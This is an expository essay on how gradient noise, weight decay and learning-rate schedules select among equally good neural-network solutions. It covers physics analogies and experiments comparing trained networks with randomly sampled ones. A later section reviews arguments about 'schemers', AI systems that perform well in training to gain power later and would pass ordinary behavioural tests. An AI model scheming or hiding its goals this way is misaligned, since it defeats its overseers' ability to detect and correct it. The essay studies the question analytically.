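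If one weight x has the loss ½hx² and each gradient has random noise of variance s², then at learning rate η the weight keeps jumping around the minimum with a variance of about ηs²/(2h), which adds about ηs²/4 to the average loss. Halving the learning rate halves this excess without moving the network to another valley. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses a model of this kind for the final phase of language-model training and finds that the fastest way to remove the excess is eventually to lower the learning rate in inverse proportion to time. More generally, *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) finds that a theory for convex problems, which have no separate valleys, reproduces the effect of different decay lengths in the training of large models.

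Even in a single valley, the excess depends on the kind of noise. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) considers noise that vanishes at the minimum. With this noise, ordinary gradient descent converges at a constant learning rate, and lowering the rate brings no benefit. An optimiser that takes steps of a fixed size, however small the gradient, keeps jumping around the minimum, so lowering the rate helps. Whether the network has anything like a temperature therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on the loss and the noise.

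*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) comes closer to testing slow cooling, because it studied transformers that could either memorise their training tasks or learn a general rule. Its theory predicted that, with enough training, the models would fully adopt memorisation wherever that had the lower loss, but they fell short of this. Gradually decaying the learning rate brought them closer to the prediction. The paper calls its comparison of this decay with slow cooling "very rough", and some of the improvement could have come from settling further into the same valley. If the comparison holds, slow cooling favoured the solution with the lower loss, which here was memorisation.

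Yang and colleagues trained 20 digit classifiers at each of many combinations of learning rate and batch size. With stronger noise, the networks moved between valleys for longer, and their final weights were further apart. Glass does the opposite, ending up with less disorder when it keeps rearranging for longer. The difference probably comes from the starting point. A hot liquid has already lost all trace of its earlier arrangement, and slow cooling narrows down where it can end. The 20 networks all started from the same initial weights, so longer movement first had to spread them out.

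## How noise and weight decay choose among solutions of equal loss

When many solutions have exactly the same loss and no barrier separates them, the loss has no gradient along the set, so even a very weak influence can determine where training ends. A similar effect occurs in magnets, where heat can select one pattern from many that have equal energy.

### Order by disorder

*Order as an effect of disorder* (Villain, Bidaux and colleagues, 1980) analysed a grid of spins arranged in alternating columns, A and B. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way in an A column and opposite ways in a B column. A weaker force acts between the columns. In a ground state, each A column points entirely up or entirely down and each B column alternates. An alternating column pulls its neighbours up and down equally, so reversing any whole column leaves the energy unchanged. A grid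 of 1,000 columns therefore has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ground states, which is an entropy of 693 nats. If each column has 1,000 spins, that is less than 0.001 nats per spin, and the entropy per spin goes to zero as the grid grows.

At exactly zero temperature, the A columns therefore point up or down at random. Just above zero, they all line up because of faults in the B columns, where two neighbouring spins point the same way. Suppose a fault takes 10kT of energy when the A columns on either side point opposite ways. If both point up, a fault made of two up spins might take only 5kT. Such faults fit in only half the positions, but they are still about 74 times as common as faults between opposite columns. So a B column has more ways to fluctuate when the A columns beside it are parallel. With 1,000 spins in the B column, the A columns are about 28 times as likely to be parallel as opposite, and with 10,000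 spins the ratio exceeds 10¹⁴.

Cooling makes the faults rarer, but in an infinite grid the preference persists at every low temperature above zero. The grid is therefore ordered as it cools towards zero, but not at exactly zero.

The A columns can still be all up or all down. Reversing every spin changes neither the energy of a ground state nor the energy needed to create faults in it, so heat cannot favour either direction. *Geometrically frustrated antiferromagnets* (2009) gives the general rule that fluctuations can remove an accidental degeneracy, but not one that follows from a symmetry. In *Order by Disorder, Without Order, in a Two-Dimensional Spin System*, Biskup, Chayes and Kivelson proved that fluctuations in one model reduce a highly degenerate set of ground states to two, one with local order along rows and the other along columns. Some accidental degeneracies survive too. *Low-temperature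 properties of classical, geometrically frustrated antiferromagnets* cites simulations in which freely rotating spins on the lattice of spin ice apparently stayed disordered at low temperature.

### Weight decay on a curve of perfect solutions

Something similar happens when training a network with two weights. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always the input itself. The loss (ab − 1)² is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so the weights (4, 0.25) fit as well as (1, 1). *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) analyzes how the weights move during training in this model.

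With very small steps, gradient descent follows

da/dt = −2(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −2(ab − 1)a.

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b and subtracting shows that a² − b² never changes. Where a run meets the curve depends entirely on where it started. Weight decay adds a penalty μ(a² + b²) to the loss, and the same calculation then gives

d(a² − b²)/dt = −4μ(a² − b²).

The imbalance between the weights now shrinks exponentially, and the network slides along the curve towards |a| = |b|. For μ = 0.001 and a start at (4, 0.25), the equation gives these values:

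| Time | a | b | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.06 |
| 250 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.19 |
| 500 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 2.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 2.02 |

A network that starts away from the curve reaches it within about one unit of time, so fitting the data is hundreds of times faster than moving along it. The penalty also pulls the product ab slightly below 1, to 0.999 at the end.

Two endpoints remain, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Flipping both signs changes neither the loss nor the penalty, so weight decay does not select between them. The sign of a + b never changes under these equations, so the starting point determines which endpoint a run reaches. If half the runs end at each, the entropy over weights is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The behavioural entropy is zero, because both endpoints multiply the input by the same number.

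*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that the same two phases occur much more generally. In the limit of small weight decay λ, training first behaves as if there were no weight decay and settles on a set of minima. After a time of order 1/λ, it begins to drift along that set in the direction that reduces the sum of the squared weights fastest. The theorem requires a smooth loss and a well-behaved set of minima.

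As in the magnet, the order of the limits matters. If training time goes to infinity at each fixed λ and λ then goes to zero, the network reaches a solution with small weights. If λ is zero from the start, the network stays at the first equal-loss solution it reaches. Similarly, a KL penalty whose coefficient goes to zero selects one of the many policies with equal reward, which omitting the penalty does not do.

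### What gradient noise does along the curve

Training on random batches can move the weights (a, b) to the same two points without any weight decay. For one training example, let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. The derivative with respect to a is then gb, and with respect to b it is ga. A step with learning rate η therefore gives

a′ = a − ηgb and b′ = b − ηga,

and, after squaring and subtracting,

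a′² − b′² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²).

Every small step with a non-zero g shrinks the imbalance. If the training answers contain random errors, g keeps fluctuating even on the curve. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an average g² of 1, the imbalance falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10,000 steps. At the same learning rate, the weight decay in the table takes 25,000 steps to produce the same reduction. If the training answers are exact, g is zero everywhere on the curve, so the network stops where it first fits the data.

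Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared this with thermal noise, which is equally strong in every direction. Thermal noise made a² − b² spread ever more widely instead of shrinking. Thermal noise favours wide places, and the valley around the curve is widest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the curve is infinitely long, and the extra length offsets the narrowing. If p = ab, a small area da db equals da dp/|a|, and the loss depends only on p. Every doubling of a is therefore equally probable, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 1,000 and 2,000. Gradient noise selects among the solutions because it pushes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a.

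Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, express the effect as an extra term in the loss. To first order in the learning rate, training in finite steps on random batches resembles smooth descent on

F = average loss + γ|w|² + (η/4) × average |gradient|²,

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, γ is the strength of weight decay and the last average runs over batches. They call the last term an effective entropy and its push on the weights an entropic force. In the two-weight model the squared gradient is g²(a² + b²), so the term acts like weight decay with μ equal to a quarter of η times the average g². The analogy with order by disorder is imperfect here. Heat favours the magnetic states that fluctuate most, while this term pushes a network towards weights whose gradients are smallest and vary least.

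The extra term breaks most continuous symmetries of the loss. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a continuous symmetry can survive only if it leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. A rotation does this, but multiplying a by 3 and dividing b by 3 does not. Sign flips and reorderings of the hidden units survive. In a layer of 512 such units, the noise can determine how each unit divides its scale between incoming and outgoing weights, but it leaves all 512! orders equally good.

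Training can therefore single out a nearly unique solution even when the stated loss is degenerate, meaning that many solutions minimize it equally well. If weight decay is counted as part of the objective, then the objective was never degenerate, but this doesn't account for gradient noise, whose effect depends on the learning rate and batch size, which are not part of any objective.

### When the selection changes behaviour

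In the two-weight model, the selection changes only the weights. The main example in *Neural Thermodynamics*, deep linear networks, is similar. The theory predicts that gradient noise makes the hidden layers of separately trained networks match, up to rotation and scale, whatever their initial weights. Weight decay alone does not do this. The solutions that the noise selects among all give the same output for every input, so the networks become more alike internally without any change in behaviour.

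In other models, points on the zero-loss set compute different functions. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trained the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it. Starting from (−1, 1), training quickly reached about (0, 2), where the model would output 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moved the weights to about (1, 1), where the output is 8.

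On the line of perfect fits, the model's answer to 3 + 5 is 8 + (w₂ − w₁). If the initial weights come from a standard normal distribution, w₂ − w₁ has a standard deviation of 1.41 across seeds. Fitting the example doesn't change that difference, so the answers to 3 + 5 have the same standard deviation after fitting. Weight decay then brings them all to 8 without new data. Gradient noise could not do this, because the example always changes both weights equally, even if its label is noisy. In some deeper models, gradient noise can select between functions, and Boursier and colleagues cite a proof that it favours sparse solutions in one of them.

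Boursier and colleagues also showed that the learned function can change in a larger problem. They built a 20-by-20 table from three underlying patterns and trained a model that could use up to ten patterns on half the entries. The model soon fitted the known entries but filled in the rest badly. Much later, weight decay eliminated all but three of its patterns, and by a training time of about 10,000 the model had recovered the whole table.

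Weight decay led to the right answers in these examples because the true rules happened to have small weights. If Musat's example had come from the rule "double the second number", weight decay would have moved the model away from the correct weights, (0, 2). A penalty on |w₁| + |w₂| would have left the model there, because that sum equals 2 everywhere between (0, 2) and (2, 0). Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, found that penalties like this also produce late generalisation when the problem has a solution with the property they favour, such as few non-zero weights.

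The solution chosen can depend sharply on the penalty. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) studies linear models with a sparse true rule, exact answers and far more weights than examples, using a family of penalties that varies smoothly with a number κ. As the problem grows, the training error goes to zero for every κ except possibly 1, where the proof does not apply. The model recovers the true weights exactly when κ is below 1, but when κ is above 1, its weights are as far from the true ones as if they were all zero.

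Selection can therefore make runs agree on something that the data do not support. In the example from the discussion of reward models, people preferred response A to B by 3 to 1 and never compared either with C. If the reward model is a table of scores, a very small weight decay eventually sets r(A) to 0.55, r(B) to −0.55 and r(C) to 0. With equal reference probabilities and a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy then produces C 30 per cent of the time. Every seed would give that figure, although no human comparison included C. Agreement between runs shows that the procedure has a definite outcome, but that outcome may come from the weight decay instead of the comparisons.

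Some differences in behaviour survive both gradient noise and weight decay. Suppose a model with one weight computes w²x₁ + wx₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the answer 1. Both w = 1 and w = −1 fit perfectly. They have the same magnitude, and flipping the sign of w only flips the sign of the gradient, so neither weight decay nor gradient noise favours one. Yet they give opposite answers for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, because flipping the sign preserves the training loss but changes the function. If half the runs end at each weight, the behavioural entropy stays at ln 2 however long training continues.

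Larger networks can also end in separate regions of low loss, and drift within a region does not move a network from one to another. Kwok and colleagues repeated their experiment on pairs of image classifiers with weight decay. The trained networks differed about as much as they had without it, both in their internal activity and in the accuracy gained by combining them. This is compatible with the conclusion of *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) that SGD reaches solutions independent of the initial weights, because that conclusion applies to the position along directions of symmetry, not to which region a run enters.

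Boursier and colleagues' theorem also excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, because their weights grow forever without weight decay. It excludes reward models trained on unanimous comparisons for the same reason.

Even where the theory applies, a run may end before the drift has had much effect. A common form of weight decay shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000 per step when the learning rate is 0.0001 and the decay coefficient is 0.1. A weight that the data do not constrain would then lose only 2 per cent of its initial value over 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. Runs that started with different values would still differ, and in this case longer training would bring them together, even though their stated loss is the same.

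## Whether counting solutions predicts the one training finds

If weight decay and gradient noise can choose among solutions of equal loss, then the commonest kind of solution may not be the kind that training finds. Researchers still often reason from numbers, both to explain why neural networks generalise and to argue that advanced AI systems may acquire unintended goals. The reasoning has three premises:

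1. Many solutions fit the training data about equally well.
2. Under some measure, most of these solutions have a property P.
3. Training picks a solution with roughly the probability that the measure gives it.

If all three are true, the trained system probably has P. Physicists reason the same way about a gas. Its molecules pass through every possible arrangement, so the gas is almost always in the state with the most arrangements.

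Large networks usually satisfy the first premise, although a binary perceptron with enough data has only one solution. The second premise depends on the measure. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a blog post from 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if one joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random distance from the centre along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint inside the circle.

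The third premise is more demanding than it looks. Let V(P) be the volume of fitting solutions that have the property and V(N) the volume of those that don't. Let b(P) and b(N) be the average factors by which training favours a solution of each kind over a uniform random draw. Then

odds of P after training = [V(P)/V(N)] × [b(P)/b(N)].

Counting gives only the first ratio, and the second can be just as extreme. In a network with 100,000 weights, a preference of 0.001 nats per weight amounts to a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. In the binary perceptron, almost all solutions are isolated, but stable algorithms almost never find an isolated one, so the count predicts the wrong outcome.

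### Guessing weights until they fit

In 2023 Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that don't. On this view, gradient descent finds good networks mainly because most fitting networks are good. They tested it with guess and check, which draws random weights repeatedly until a network classifies every training example correctly. Guess and check satisfies the third premise by construction, so any difference between its networks and those from gradient descent would come from a bias in training, but they found little difference.

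In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced that result to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 small image classifiers with SGD and 2,000 by guess and check, using 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With starting weights scaled in the usual way, SGD averaged 96.3 per cent.

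The large starting weights had made SGD stop early. They produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is already tiny and the gradients nearly vanish. Guess and check was unaffected, because rescaling a whole layer of these networks changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already made no training errors, but SGD still improved their test accuracy in almost every case. SGD did this partly by moving the decision boundary further from the training images, because the loss keeps falling as this margin grows, even when no errors remain. Margin doesn't fully explain SGD's advantage, though. After a single epoch, SGD networks had margins similar to those of the guess-and-check networks, and they were still more accurate at equal margins.

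Adding layers made the guessed networks less accurate, and the SGD networks either got worse too or stayed the same. Widening the layers helped the SGD networks but made little difference to the guessed ones.

Even the guessed networks did far better than the 50 per cent expected from chance, because random weights do not produce random functions. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe a theoretical argument for why this should lead to generalisation, which can be put as follows. Suppose random weights compute the true rule with probability p. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n independent examples with probability below e^(−εn). Since a random draw fits the data with probability at least p, the share of fitting draws that are this bad is on average at most

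e^(−εn)/p.

If p is 10⁻²⁰ and ε is 0.1, about 507 examples are enough to reduce that share to 1 per cent. With enough data, a typical network that fits the data generalises well whenever the true rule is not too rare among random networks. The bound applies to randomly drawn networks and does not show how networks trained by gradient descent compare with them.

### Measuring the density of states

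Guess and check soon becomes impractical. A random yes-or-no function fits 32 labels about once in four billion tries, and Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images. To study larger datasets, Pakman and colleagues borrowed a method that physicists use to estimate the density of states, the number of configurations a system has at each energy. They replaced energy with A, the number of training images a network gets right, and Q, the number of test images it gets right, to estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that give each pair of values. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, nearly all in the layers after the first, and each weight was +1 or −1.

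The method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Suppose one combination of A and Q has a million settings and a neighbouring one has ten. An ordinary random walk would spend 100,000 times as long in the first. If the walk instead accepts each move with probability

min(1, g(old)/g(new)),

it spends equal time in both. The values of g are unknown at the start, so the algorithm sets them all to 1 and multiplies the value for the current combination by a factor f at every step, which makes the walk less likely to return there. Once the walk has visited every combination about equally often, the algorithm replaces f with its square root and repeats. As f approaches 1, the accumulated values converge to g, apart from an overall constant. Several walks covered overlapping ranges of accuracy in parallel, and the slowest of these maps still took 645 hours.

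Among settings with no training errors, the value of Q with the largest g is the accuracy of a typical fitting network. These are the results for the basic network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with gradient descent using all the training images at each step:

| Training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
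| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |

Pakman and colleagues tested three architectures on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in all six cases, but it did not always shrink steadily. For the deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6, though the gradient-trained networks varied enough between runs that the rise may be noise. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

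That conclusion depends partly on how one measures the advantage. Both methods improve with more data, which leaves less room for a large gap in percentage points. The ratio of the typical network's error rate to the trained network's, shown in the last column of the table, rose. It also rose between 30 and 600 images for the other two architectures on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The evidence that typical networks are catching up is therefore stronger for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST.

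As the dataset grew, the accuracies of fitting networks also clustered more tightly around the typical value. A random fitting network would almost certainly be close to that value, so with 600 images it would hardly ever match the accuracy that gradient descent reached. The third premise is false in these networks at every dataset size tested, although counting solutions does correctly predict that most of them do much better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten digits.

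### Why similar experiments disagree

Yang and colleagues, whose entropy maps appeared earlier, found nearly the opposite. In four kinds of task, typical networks generalised at least as well as SGD networks with the same training loss. For the task of classifying points on two spirals, the researchers calculated typical accuracy by averaging over all accuracies, weighted by exp(S), where S is the entropy at that loss and accuracy. For the other tasks, they used the test performance with the highest entropy at that loss.

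Pakman and colleagues explain the studies' different results by the amount of data used. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and found a large advantage for SGD, whereas Yang and colleagues used more and found none. The new results, with 30 to 600 examples, lie between the two.

This explanation is incomplete, because Yang and colleagues found that typical networks did better in a task with only 40 training points. They found the same with 250 digits, fewer than the 300 and 600 with which Pakman and colleagues found gradient descent well ahead. The number of weights and other parameters per training example fits the results somewhat better:

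| Experiment | Parameters per example | Which generalised better |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, digits | 1.4 | Typical networks |
| Yang and colleagues, points on two spirals | 2.9 | Typical networks |
| Yang and colleagues, house prices | 9 | Typical networks |
| Yang and colleagues, properties of polymers | 86 | Typical networks slightly, or neither |
| Pakman and colleagues, 600 digits | 127 | Gradient descent |
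| Pakman and colleagues, 30 digits | 2,532 | Gradient descent, by more points |

A result from Yang and colleagues also loosely fits the trend. When they widened a network for a spiral regression task, the advantage of typical networks shrank, and it disappeared at a width of 1,000, with over 4,000 parameters per example. Peleg and Hein's finding that extra width helps SGD but not random networks is consistent with this.

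The ratio is only a conjecture, because the experiments also differ in whether the weights were binary or continuous, and in whether they compared networks with equal loss or networks without training errors. The optimiser also matters, since a poor one makes typical networks look good by comparison. Yang and colleagues switched from SGD to Adam for the width experiment because SGD performed much worse.

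### Why degenerate solutions can win at equal loss

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a formula for how much probability different solutions receive under Bayesian sampling. Let L(w) be the average loss on n examples, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Let φ(w) be a prior, the probability density of the weights before seeing the data. Bayesian sampling then picks weights with probability proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL(w)). The free energy of a region of weight space is

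F = −ln ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw,

so the region with the lower free energy receives more probability. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the low-loss volume shrinks.

The second term comes from the volume of weights that contribute much to the integral, which are those whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than about 1/n. If the volume with excess loss below ε shrinks as ε^λ, the contributing volume is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ ln n. For one weight with loss w², the excess is below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. A flatter minimum, w⁴, has λ = 1/4. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d weights has λ = d/2.

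Degenerate solutions have smaller values of λ. The loss (ab − 1)² from the discussion of weight decay has two weights but λ = 1/2 instead of 1, because moving along the curve ab = 1 keeps the loss at zero. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* therefore treats λ as measuring a network's effective number of parameters. Symmetries that only some solutions have, such as freedom in the incoming weights of an unused unit, favour those solutions over others, but symmetries that every network of the same design shares have no such effect.

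Suppose two solutions have the same loss on 10,000 examples, one with λ = 50 and the other with λ = 100. Ignoring smaller terms, the solution with λ = 50, which is more degenerate, is favoured by a factor of 10,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁰⁰. If its loss is higher by 0.01, the log of this factor falls by 0.01n, while its lower λ still contributes 50 ln n. It then remains more probable up to about 55,000 examples, beyond which the more accurate solution is more probable. More data can therefore change the preferred solution abruptly. This result is also less sensitive to the choice of measure than a plain volume is, because replacing one smooth prior with another changes only terms that do not grow with n, as long as both priors give the solutions some probability.

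However, the formula describes weights drawn at random from the Bayesian distribution. Gradient descent follows a path from one starting point, and the blog post calls the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD its greatest source of doubt. Guess and check is a form of Bayesian sampling, with a likelihood of 1 for weights that fit every example and 0 for the rest. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks sampled this way, it moved to better networks, so it was not drawing from the same distribution. A more degenerate solution takes up more of weight space and may well be easier for gradient descent to find, but the free energy does not show how much easier.

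### From networks to goals

The counting argument about goals applies the same reasoning to a property that nobody can yet measure reliably. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers advanced systems that pursue goals and understand that they are in training. He calls such a system a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later.

Carlsmith gives the example of training a model to collect gold coins within an episode, the period over which training rewards its behaviour. A model could do well because it values gold coins within the episode, something that almost always goes with them, or the reward itself. These goals are fairly specific. A schemer could instead value paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time, and collect coins only to preserve its chances of getting what it values later. Many more goals would lead to good training performance this way,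 so, other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

The reward is degenerate in the schemer's long-term goal, meaning that different goals can earn the same reward. If a thousand such goals were equally likely and produced identical behaviour in training, ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, of uncertainty about the goal would remain however long training continued. Carlsmith notes that the goal might also drift between possibilities, or that weak influences such as regularisation might move it, as weight decay moves a network along a curve of perfect solutions.

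Calling the solutions equally good assumes that scheming works. A model gains nothing by protecting its goal if training keeps changing the goal anyway, or if the model never gets a chance to act on it. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning, which could lower its reward.

Carlsmith recognises that strong selection can outweigh a large count, just as factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. He relies more on a looser version of the argument, which does not assume that all goals are equally likely. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids them. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for goal-directed models somewhat above human level, trained with standard methods.

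### Path dependence

Whether a count of final solutions is relevant depends partly on how much the path taken during training affects the result. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes path dependence as high when similar training runs can end in models that behave very differently outside training, and low when they converge on essentially the same simple solution.

Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised very differently, and reinforcement learning runs with the same set-up often succeed or fail unpredictably. The evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which the network ends up with an exact rule whatever it did before. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent finds functions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling from the initial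 weights. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind that result requires infinitely wide networks. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

If path dependence is high, the likely outcome depends on which changes improve performance soonest. Hubinger argues that a model with a rough short-term goal, such as getting coins in this episode, might need only one change to become a schemer, which is to start valuing coins indefinitely. Everything it already knew about its trainers' wishes would then help it perform well. Getting the model to directly value what its trainers want could take a long series of corrections.

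This argument still depends partly on counting, because it matters how many suitable goals are near the model's current one. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a person who has ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles of home. If the restaurants are scattered independently, the nearest is Chinese with a probability of about 91 per cent. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood, their number hardly matters. Schemers' goals may be clustered like this, because they all require a model to care about what happens after the episode. Reward also shapes a model's goals directly before the model understands its training, which may leave it closer to a goal that does not involve scheming.

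If path dependence is low, Hubinger compares the final models by simplicity (how much information their weights must contain) and speed (how much computation they need to run). A schemer can have a simple goal but must repeatedly work out how to behave. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal.

Low path dependence does not by itself make counting reliable. Suppose a classifier trains on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. It could sort them perfectly by either colour or shape. In Hubinger's account, models trained this way always learn colour. Giving the two rules equal probability predicts ln 2 of behavioural entropy, but the runs have none. They agree because training favours colour, which counting the two rules does not reveal.

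### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are more functions of the second kind, so by that reasoning training should produce one of them.

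Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the functions that fit the training data have an entropy of about 990 million nats. Fewer than one in 10 to the power of 180 million of these functions would get even half of the other problems right, yet trained networks generalise. Networks can also learn the functions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers trained networks to fit the training data while doing little better than chance on new data, and found many such networks close to the good ones in weight space.

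They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no known reason to favour any of them. They also dispute that a trained system has a goal separate from its behaviour, which training could set to almost anything. In their view, a goal is a description of patterns in behaviour, so one should predict behaviour first and infer goals from it. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

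Several commenters on the essay objected that its overfitting example counts functions, while training searches over weights, and a simple function can have far more weight settings than a complex one. If memorising the data uses 900 bits of a 1,000-bit program, the other 100 are free, so 2¹⁰⁰ programs memorise the data. If the general rule uses only 200 bits, 2⁸⁰⁰ programs implement it. Counting programs therefore predicts generalisation. This is the same effect as the smaller λ of a degenerate solution, and the typical networks that Pakman and colleagues mapped show that it occurs in practice.

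Steven Byrnes argued on these grounds that counting and simplicity are the same argument. A program that accepts whatever goal is in memory is shorter than one that specifies a particular goal, so it has more versions. But the answer depends on quantities nobody has measured. If it takes 50 bits to specify the intended goal and 30 to specify the planning that turns an arbitrary goal into good training behaviour, schemers outnumber models with the intended goal by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. Swapping the two figures reverses the ratio. Byrnes replied to a similar point that a powerful AI system would need the ability to plan anyway, so the argument should not count it as extra length for schemers. That seems right about the weights, but scheming would still use more computation each time the model runs.

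Another defence is that human-friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable measure. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that this defence has the same weakness, because it counts measures instead of goals. The post also compares training with evolution, which readily selects for legs even though most genomes that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse might produce a creature without them. It still treats counts as some evidence, but gives them less weight the less the counted space resembles what training searches.

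### What measurements of accuracy leave open about goals

The two sides mostly disagree about the second and third premises. Carlsmith and Hubinger think it is reasonable to give schemers substantial weight while the biases of training are poorly understood. Belrose and Pope reject both equal weighting and the idea that goals are the right things to weight. The network experiments support Belrose and Pope against counting functions, which predicts very poorly what training finds. They also support the reply that counting settings of the network weights can predict much better. But neither side can assume from these experiments that gradient descent samples those settings uniformly, since in several of them it found extremely rare solutions.

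The experiments do not establish whether training favours schemers. In Peleg and Hein's experiments and those of Pakman and colleagues, training favoured networks that were accurate on new examples of the same kind. A memorising network does badly on such examples, but a capable schemer would do well on them, so a bias towards accuracy would not disfavour it in the same way. Training might still disfavour scheming for another reason, such as the extra computation it requires.

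A density-of-states map for goals would need to measure a network's goal instead of its test accuracy. Ordinary behavioural tests could not do this, because schemers would get the same score as the models developers want. Even with a suitable measure, the method would be hard to scale, because mapping part of the weight space of a network with 150,000 binary weights took weeks.

Simpler unintended goals are easier to study. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training episodes was enough to correct this, because the two goals earned different rewards in those episodes. Moving the coin would not expose a schemer, because a schemer would collect it wherever it was.

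## What repeated training runs show, and how to tell an undetermined objective from an unfinished search

Researchers can train the same language model several times with different seeds and compare the results. If the runs behave differently, the training procedure has between-run entropy. The comparison alone does not show whether the objective left the behaviour undetermined or the search stopped too early.

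### Underspecification and predictive multiplicity

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently on other inputs. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues made the term standard in 2020, with examples from image recognition, medicine and language. Their definition refers only to equal test scores, so it covers both an undetermined objective and an unfinished search. It also doesn't measure how underspecified a procedure is. If one run in a hundred behaves differently from the rest, the behavioural entropy is 0.06 nats, and if half do, it is 0.69 nats, but the procedure is underspecified in both cases.

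Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with nearly equal accuracy give conflicting answers to individual cases, including cases like those in training. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates it with two fine-tuned models that are each 60 per cent accurate but whose predictions overlap on only 20 per cent of cases. This is the smallest overlap possible at that accuracy, because two models that are each right on 60 of 100 cases must both be right on at least 20. For models that always give the same answer to the same input, the entropy of the answer to one case cannot exceed the behavioural entropy, because a model's whole behaviour determines its answer to that case.

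The best-known early example is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out examples like those used in training. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Zero is far below chance, so some copies must have consistently applied a wrong rule, such as treating sentences with the same words as equivalent.

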